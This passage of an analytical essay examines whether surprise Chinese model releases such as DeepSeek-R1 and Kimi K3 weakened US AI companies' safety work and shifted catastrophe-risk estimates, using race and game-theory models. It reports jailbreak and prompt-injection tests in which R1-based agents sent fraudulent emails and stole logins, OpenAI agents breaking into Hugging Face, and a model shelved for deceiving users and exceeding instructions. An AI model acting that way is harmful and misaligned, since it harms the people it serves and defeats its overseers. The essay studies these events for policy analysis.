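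Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, and a surprise release can create or reveal that situation. Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it had already clarified in April that it remained free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). But the promises as written match the basic race model, in which a leader can do only as much safety work as its lead allows.

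Anthropic's revision of its promise to pause is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment. Anthropic was acting on a forecast. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The revised policy also added duties, such as regular public reports on risk, so the weaker promise does not prove that Anthropic did less safety work.

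R1 is unlikely to have been the main cause of these clauses. Anthropic had already reserved the right, in earlier policies, to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The clauses also cover competitors in general, and each company's nearest competitors were American.

### Time spent on testing

Testing time could be a better measure of safety work than written policies, because a hurried company can shorten its tests without changing any rule. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, and the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4.

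Most of the known shortening of OpenAI's tests came before DeepSeek was a serious rival, so these two cases alone don't show that R1 made OpenAI hurry. In May 2024, eight months before R1, OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week, according to employees who spoke to The Washington Post. It presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference.

The reports rely largely on anonymous sources and cover one company. The number of days spent on testing is also a rough measure of care, because automated tests can cover more in a week than people once could, and OpenAI was relying more on such tests by 2025. A fair comparison would need figures for the staff, computing power and time that each company spent on each model, before and after January 2025. Companies have not published these figures.

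In early February 2025, soon after R1, OpenAI released deep research without giving any information about safety tests. When Transformer asked, OpenAI said it had tested both the underlying model and the added risk from web browsing. It planned to publish the full safety document only when the product became generally available, although subscribers paying $200 a month could already use it. This lapse is consistent with OpenAI rushing, since Altman had promised the week before to bring releases forward. But OpenAI only delayed publishing its tests, and there is no evidence that it skipped them.

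### Safeguards on Chinese models

In December 2024, before R1 came out, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, quoted in Transformer, saw strong similarities with the promises that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. In its later paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher when combined with the filters on DeepSeek's own service. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

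Outside testers were much more critical. Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk that when Anthropic tested whether models would give out hard-to-find information about biological weapons, a DeepSeek model did worse than almost any other and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". Security researchers who tried to get around R1's safeguards reported that every attack succeeded.

CAISI found a similar weakness in September 2025. When it used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, the updated R1 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The updated R1 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that the models handled while working as agents. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions,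 and in the simulation some sent fraudulent emails or stole login details.

Amodei runs a competitor and CAISI is part of the US government, so either could be biased. But the independent attacks on R1 support their findings, and a difference of 94% to 8% is too large to be explained by small choices in the test. The evidence on Moonshot is weaker. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, but the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests do not show which were better.

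DeepSeek's models may have weak safeguards because the company trails its rivals and skips precautions to keep up, because it is small and has few safety staff, or because its customers and regulators ask for other things. If the first explanation is right, DeepSeek should have become more careful as it caught up and less careful as it fell back, but the tests cover too few models to show whether it did.

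K3 allows a test of how the leaders respond. It was a powerful model with weak protection against misuse in cyberattacks, which is close to the situation OpenAI's clause describes. If such releases quickly led to weaker safeguards, OpenAI should have relaxed its rules in the following months, but it tightened them.

### The delays of 2026

On 18 August 2026, a month after K3, OpenAI announced that it was slowing some of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

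OpenAI also began to monitor its strongest models' internal activity as they produced each token, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it underestimated what that model could do. The new system adds about 20% to the computing power needed, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

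A 20% overhead would delay a company by roughly one month if its effective computing power grows tenfold a year (12 × log(1.2) / log(10) ≈ 0.95 months). That estimate is probably too high, because the overhead applies to only part of OpenAI's computing. A one-month delay would use up a fifth of a five-month lead over K3, but it could erase a lead of only a few weeks.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was partly commercial, since few businesses want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions.

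In November Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's main training run from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights.

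Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on a forum in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Such a gap would less easily explain the transfer of 100 people.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of that time. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continued. If the estimate is right, the delay's benefit depends mainly on whether Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the next model safer. Commenting on earlier, temporary changes of pace at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable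 pacing" and should use the extra time to build serious controls.

### Whether a comfortable lead made the delays possible

Anthropic was in a better position to wait than most companies. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Chinese companies had become less worrying because blocks on distillation were making them fall behind. Both observations fit the idea that a longer lead allows more safety work.

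OpenAI's decisions fit less well with the idea that closer rivals do less safety work. Its August pause came when Chinese models lagged by less than they had before K3. Karpf also described Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, so OpenAI was holding models back while it was behind its main American rival. In a simple race for first place, a company in that position should have hurried.

The danger posed by its models explains OpenAI's decisions better than the lead over Chinese models does. An unreleased model had broken into another company's systems, and a stronger one was approaching the highest risk level in OpenAI's own framework. This fits the theoretical models in which companies slow down once the risk of disaster grows fast enough, even if rivals are close. The lead may still limit how long a company is willing to wait. All of these delays lasted weeks, less than the lead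 of five or six months.

### American and Chinese pressure

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of that estimated lead over Chinese models.

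In the basic race model, the rival with the smallest ratio of lead to enmity limits the leader's safety. If an American rival is three months behind and a Chinese one is 6 to 12 months behind, the Chinese company sets the limit only if enmity towards it is more than two to four times as high. That is possible, because many American officials and executives would consider a Chinese victory much worse than an American rival's. But competition for customers and investors is mostly among American companies, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blamed "commercial incentives" for encouraging a race to the bottom.

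R1 and K3 probably added less pressure on safety work than their publicity suggested, because American companies already faced closer rivals at home. OpenAI was already shortening its tests when its main competitors were American, and a close American rival is enough to cancel Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead.

Competitive pressure from China may be harder to remove than pressure among Western companies. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", but he doubted that this was possible between the United States and China. If an American law slowed all the leading American companies together, how long they could wait would depend mainly on how far behind Chinese companies were.

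## From a closer race to the probability of catastrophe

People who agreed that DeepSeek-R1 had shortened the American lead still disagreed about whether this made a catastrophe more likely. Some expected a shorter lead to make companies careless, while others expected it to push governments towards an agreement. A person has to decide which effect they expect before a surprise release can change their estimate of the risk.

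### How far one release can move the estimate

The observer in the earlier worked example gave American leads of 3, 9 and 18 months probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% before R1, and about 51%, 43% and 6% after it. To get from there to a risk, the observer also needs a probability of catastrophe for each lead. Suppose these are 20%, 15% and 12%, which are again illustrative numbers. The total risk before the release is

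$$0.2 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 15\% + 0.3 \times 12\% = 15.1\%$$

With the later weights, the probability of catastrophe is 17.4%. If no release comes, it falls to 14.4%. The table repeats the calculation for an observer who thinks long leads are the dangerous ones and for one who thinks medium leads are the most dangerous.

| Most dangerous lead | Risk at 3, 9 and 18 months | Before | After a release | After no release |
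|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20%, 15%, 12% | 15.1% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| Long | 12%, 15%, 20% | 15.9% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Middling | 15%, 20%, 12% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

In the second row, R1 is good news. For the observer in the third row, it hardly matters. The third row roughly matches Stafford and colleagues' model of hostile rivals, in which a laggard is most dangerous when it is close enough to gamble but too far behind to win safely.

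Even in the first row, the rise is only 2.3 percentage points. It could not exceed 4.9 points, because an observer who became certain of a 3-month lead would still put the risk at 20%. Anyone whose estimate doubled in January 2025 must have either believed that a short lead is far more dangerous than a long one or reacted to something other than the lead. The reader who had already studied V3 and the preview of R1, and so expected the release, would have raised their estimate only from 17.4% to 17.5%.

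The rise should not have been permanent either. A year after R1, the measured lag was more than nine months. An observer who treated that measurement as conclusive would have fallen back to 15%, slightly below the starting point.

The release may also have frightened companies into hurrying. If this added one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe at every size of lead, the total risk after R1 would be 18.4%, and the forecast before the release should have been 15.3%.

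The three risks are the weakest numbers in the calculation. Nobody has measured them, and they can change with people's decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The 20% is therefore partly a forecast of how people will behave when the lead is 3 months.

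### Less room for caution

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian in the week Nvidia's shares fell that a closer race is usually bad for safety. He argued that a competitor that thinks it is far ahead can be prudent and still expect to stay ahead, but one that thinks its rival is level has to speed up and may pay less attention to safety.

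His argument covers every step from a shorter lead to a smaller safety margin. The basic race model supports it, but there is little evidence that R1 made American companies hurry or cut their safety work.

Bengio's word "usually" allows for exceptions, and the important one is a leader that is far enough ahead to be prudent but still isn't. For example, OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, when American companies seemed comfortably ahead of China and Google was the closer rival. Bengio's argument is therefore much stronger for a leader's nearest rival than for a Chinese company further behind.

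### One leading power or two

Amodei thought that R1 made export controls "even more existentially important". In an essay published days after Nvidia's fall, he argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have those chips. If China gets them too, he argued, the world will be *bipolar*, with two sides holding such systems, and China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, in his view, the world will be *unipolar*, at least for a while, and AI that helps to build better AI might then turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one.

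In this argument, R1 is evidence that Chinese engineers are very good. If skill no longer holds China back, chips are the main obstacle left, and removing that obstacle would hurt the United States more than it would have seemed to before R1.

Amodei worried mostly about who would hold power. He expected a Chinese government that matched the United States in AI to act with fewer restraints abroad, and he wanted to deny it military dominance while letting its people share in advances in medicine and science. This danger is different from losing control of AI, but it should add something to the 3-month risk if permanent domination by an authoritarian state counts as a catastrophe. If only loss of control counts, the reason to raise the estimate would have to be a different one, such as Amodei's point elsewhere that a lead leaves room for careful work.

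404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one "aren't really the only choices available to us". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in a model would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asked why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it were powerful enough to make these irrelevant.

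That question is hard for Amodei to answer because his argument works best in a narrow range, where AI is powerful enough for a lead of some months to decide who runs the world but still controllable enough for the winner to stay in charge of it. Bauschard also asked how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, which the 2025 essay did not discuss.

### Why a close race might favour a truce

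In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from R1. They doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced o3, but argued that if China had, both countries should race less.

They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with an opponent at mile zero, may as well run, but two runners who both start at mile zero should agree to cancel. If losing is ten times as bad as winning is good, running beats cancelling only for someone with more than about a 91% chance of winning. At even odds, both runners are much better off cancelling.

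A shorter lead should therefore make the United States more interested in an agreement, which is a reason to choose the second row of the table. Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint American and Chinese frontier AI laboratory, with shared control and profits, so that both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. As a model for verification, they cited New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia verified cuts in their nuclear weapons, though they conceded that its inspections had broken down over the war in Ukraine.

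Goldstein and Salib also answered the objection that AI, unlike a footrace, has momentum, meaning that each extra bit of lead may be worth more than the last. In their example, being 5% better wins an extra 5% of the world economy, while being 10% better wins 20%. They replied that this makes racing least rewarding at a tie, because the first step ahead earns the least.

That reply looks wrong to me as a general claim about races, and the economics literature is against it.

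A competitor must be 5% ahead before it can be 10% ahead, so part of the value of a 5% lead is the chance to extend it to 10%. The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) that competitors in a multi-stage race try harder as the gap between them narrows.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement "seems extremely unstable" if the race is tight, because each side could break out of it quickly and a few months might be decisive.

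*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that quotes him, tests this with a simple model. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, *D* the harm of a disaster, and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds while the other pauses expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is worse than zero when

$$q > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

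If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Below it, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. Above it, the game is a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to pause. The formula does not include the size of the lead, so on this account R1 could not have made a possible agreement impossible.

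The lead does affect how much each side must trust the other to pause. With *q* at 15% and the same ninefold harm, the post's payoffs imply that evenly matched rivals should each pause if they are at least 63% sure that the other will. If one has an 80% chance of winning, it needs to be 73% sure, while the laggard needs to be 40% sure. A shorter lead therefore makes the leader easier to persuade to pause and the laggard harder to persuade. In this model, Goldstein and Salib are right about the effect on Washington, but they leave out the effect on Beijing.

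The model also assumes that both sides believe in the danger. If Chinese leaders put *q* at 2%, they would want to build while the United States paused, and more trust between the two sides would not change that.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, saw R1 as ending any hope of a comfortable monopoly on AI. *A COLD WAR MODEL FOR AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025) called R1 "a dangerous inflection point" and noted that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb had lasted only four years.

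Hendrycks and Schmidt make the full argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper written with Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. As the AI Safety Newsletter explains in a piece of the same title, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to threaten its rivals' security, or lose control and put every state in danger. Rivals lose either way, so they will threaten to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks on data centres, and the threat may be enough to stop it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

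Critics attacked nearly every step, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to them:

- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that fully automated AI research could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one.
- David Abecassis thought automated research might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, too fast for a rival to react. They replied that most projections give months to years.
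- Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, pointed out that stopping a project costs a state about as much as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project in both cases. Why would it stop?

The RAND objection is the strongest, because a threat deters a state only if the state is better off obeying it than ignoring it. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that threats would still force a determined state to spend resources on protection, steer it away from the riskiest methods and reveal its intentions. Those benefits are real, but they amount to delay and warning, which is less than deterrence.

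R1 matters less to this argument than its proponents suggested, because sabotaging a data centre takes hackers or missiles, and a country with poor AI models may have plenty of both. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. By that reasoning, China has less cause for desperate measures if it is close behind than if it is far behind, so a release like R1 should slightly lower the risk of war.

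### Whether the incentives are those of a race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, accepts that companies and countries are racing but denies that this shows they have good reason to. She compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a neighbouring city's haste is no reason to think one's own horse is safe.

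If she is right, R1 showed how fast rivals were advancing, but not whether advanced AI would be beneficial or catastrophic. The reply is that a competitor should still hurry if it would lose nothing from a rival's AI disaster but a great deal from a rival's success. The forum post's formula covers this case, since racing is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is low enough. Grace's point also applies better to countries than to companies, because a company that falls behind loses customers and investors this year, whatever happens to the world later.

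Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that winning could matter enormously, but argues that safety rules have so little effect on who wins that "even the sign is uncertain". If so, a shorter lead is a weak reason to drop them.

### Whether anyone would spend a lead on safety

Bengio's argument and half of Amodei's depend on leaders using a comfortable lead to be careful. On Amodei's account, the value of extra time also depends on when it comes. In September 2026 he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers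 used it for alignment.

If that is right, the months that R1 cut from the lead in January 2025 mattered little compared with the months that K3 cut in July 2026.

The leaders in the AI race have so far used little of their lead for safety. In mid-July 2026, just before K3 came out, Anthropic was urging tighter export controls to extend the lead, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Anthropic did give up at least six weeks of training in November, a fraction of its lead, for safety work. Trump, whose government could have required every leading company to do the same, instead treated the lead as something to protect and cited its size as a reason to refuse any slowdown.

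An observer who thinks leaders will behave like Trump should assign closer values to the three risks in the table, because the 18-month lead would then add little safety. If the risks are 16%, 15% and 14%, a release raises the total risk only from 14.9% to 15.4%.

### Whether the laggard is less careful

A Chinese company close behind its American rivals is more worrying if it is also more reckless than they are. Anthropic and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models did far worse than American ones at refusing malicious requests. But refusing such requests protects against misuse by people, and is weak evidence of whether a company can keep a powerful system under control.

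The most serious known failure to control AI involved a leader in the race, OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. 钟 (Zhong Yan, 2026) blamed American policy in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. It said the United States lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety. A party outlet has obvious reasons to write this. The incident is also partly a result of OpenAI's lead, since a weaker model might not have managed the break-in.

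Chinese officials take the danger seriously, at least in writing. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that policymakers there had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Beijing warned, in a new safety framework, of AI development that accelerates itself.

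Some Chinese companies are trying to bring about such acceleration. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". American companies are also automating their research, and have gone further. The evidence supports the claim that Chinese developers guard less against misuse, but not yet the claim that they would be more likely to lose control of a system as strong as the best American ones, because they have not had such a system.

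### Whether China would accept limits

Goldstein and Salib's truce would need China's agreement, and until late 2026 there was little sign in authoritative Chinese sources that the leadership worried enough about losing control of AI to bargain over it.

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* went further than before in an essay titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement), AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay adds that no single country can handle such risks alone.

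In the stag hunt model, this kind of belief makes an agreement possible. The essay's proposals are much more modest. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines, warning and emergency systems, and AI that always stays under human control, but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment. Countries would build trust by starting with subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and services for ordinary people. The essay contains no call to slow down or to limit computing power or training.

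Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. Qing Yuan argues that these have damaged trust and made it hard to cooperate on military AI, on sharing open models and on assessing risks. This directly conflicts with Amodei's plan, which would keep chips from China while asking it to cooperate later. When Amodei proposed this in September, China's commerce ministry called his essay proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI", and some Chinese researchers accused him of wanting cooperation and containment at once (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

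It is uncertain how much the *Qiushi* essay reveals about policy. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan considered it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared, and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

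This makes a narrow agreement more likely than it looked in January 2025, but an agreement to slow frontier AI development is still unlikely. R1 and K3 may have made China harder to persuade, because a country that is catching up has less to gain from freezing the race where it stands. The releases also helped to justify the export controls that are the main grievance in the *Qiushi* essay.

### Dangerous abilities in open-weight models

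Hendrycks and colleagues also feared people outside the race. If capable AI hackers and virologists were widely available, a small group could more easily cause a catastrophe. This danger depends on when anyone first publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

The strongest Chinese companies still publish their model weights. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周 [Zhou Li], 2026), on AI's development and global governance, lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as open-weight models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of finding software weaknesses, and Zhou reports that this beat GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. One test is weak evidence of general hacking ability, especially as K3 never managed to take over a browser in the British and American tests. But the result shows that an open model can lead on a particular dangerous skill while trailing overall.

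A longer American lead would delay this route but not close it. American companies publish weights too. Meta released an open version of its strongest model in August 2026, according to Zhou. The length of the lead does determine how much time defenders have. If an American company finds that its new model can break into common software, and an open Chinese model can do the same five months later, software makers have about five months to repair the flaws. Chinese developers reply that open weights also help defenders, because security teams can inspect and adapt them.

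In the worked example, a danger that is the same at every lead raises all the totals but doesn't change the effect of a release. If open weights add three percentage points at every lead, the observer's estimate still rises by 2.3 points, from 18.1% to 20.4%. The comparison between leads should therefore include only the part of the danger that depends on the defenders' head start.

### Counting one release twice

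A strong Chinese model may appear because China is close to the frontier, or because AI is advancing quickly for everyone. Both are plausible reasons for alarm, but someone who counts the surprise twice, in full for each explanation, will become too alarmed.

Suppose an observer thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, short and long leads are equally likely, and the speed of progress is independent of the length of the lead. The chance of a release like R1 is as follows.

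| | Short lead | Long lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 60% | 40% |
| Slow progress | 40% | 10% |

By Bayes' rule, a release raises the probabilities of fast progress and of a short lead from 50% to 67% each. A careless observer might raise both to 80% by ignoring each explanation for the release when estimating the other. The observer would assume slow progress when estimating the lead, which makes a release four times as likely if the lead is short, and then assume a long lead when estimating progress, which makes a release four times as likely if progress is fast.

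If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, plus five percentage points if progress is fast and another five if the lead is short, the correct estimate rises from 15% to 16.7%. The careless estimate rises from 15% to 18%, nearly twice the increase.

R1 was better evidence about the lead than about how fast the frontier was moving. People who had already raised their estimate of the risk because of OpenAI's o1 and o3 had no reason to raise it again when a Chinese company matched o1, except because of what they learned about China and about how easily others could follow.

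News of faster progress and news of a closer race can also overlap. When everyone progresses faster, a lead measured in months shrinks even if the capability gap stays the same. Raising the probability of catastrophe once for the faster pace and again for the shorter lead would then count the same change twice.

### Recorded forecasts before and after the releases

A few prominent people have given probabilities of AI catastrophe both before and after R1's release. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told BBC radio in late December 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. According to Zhong, he gave the same range at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, six months after R1, but this time for the chance of AI getting completely out of control.

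Amodei said in a 2023 podcast that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. His estimate may have risen, since 25% is the top of his earlier range, but R1 was one of many events in the almost two years between the remarks.

The best evidence on K3 is an explanation from Amodei that includes no number. Two months after K3's release, he wrote that he had become convinced that the industry must slow down. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He did not list K3 as a reason, although he has written more about Chinese competition than almost any other head of an AI company.

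None of these records isolates the effect of R1 or K3. To do that, the same forecasters would have to answer the same question shortly before and shortly after a release, and also give their estimates of the lead. Even then the effect might be hard to see, because a change of two percentage points is small compared with a range as wide as 10–20%.
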